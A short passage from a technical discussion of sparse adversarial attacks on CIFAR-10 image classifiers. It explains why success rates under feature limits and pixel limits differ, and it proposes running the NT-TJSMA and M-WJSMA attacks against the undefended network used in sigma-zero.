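| *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* | Pixels | None |

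A limit of 24 features allows changes to between 8 and 24 pixels of a colour image, so success rates under a feature limit and a pixel limit are not directly comparable, even when the number is the same.

The missing test would be fairly easy to run. The undefended CIFAR-10 network used in *σ-zero* is publicly available. Its input images have 3,072 features, the same number as the images Combey and colleagues attacked, and the pair search fits in memory at that size. Running NT-TJSMA and M-WJSMA on this network without a target class, and counting the features and pixels they change, would show how far they are from current attacks on both measures.
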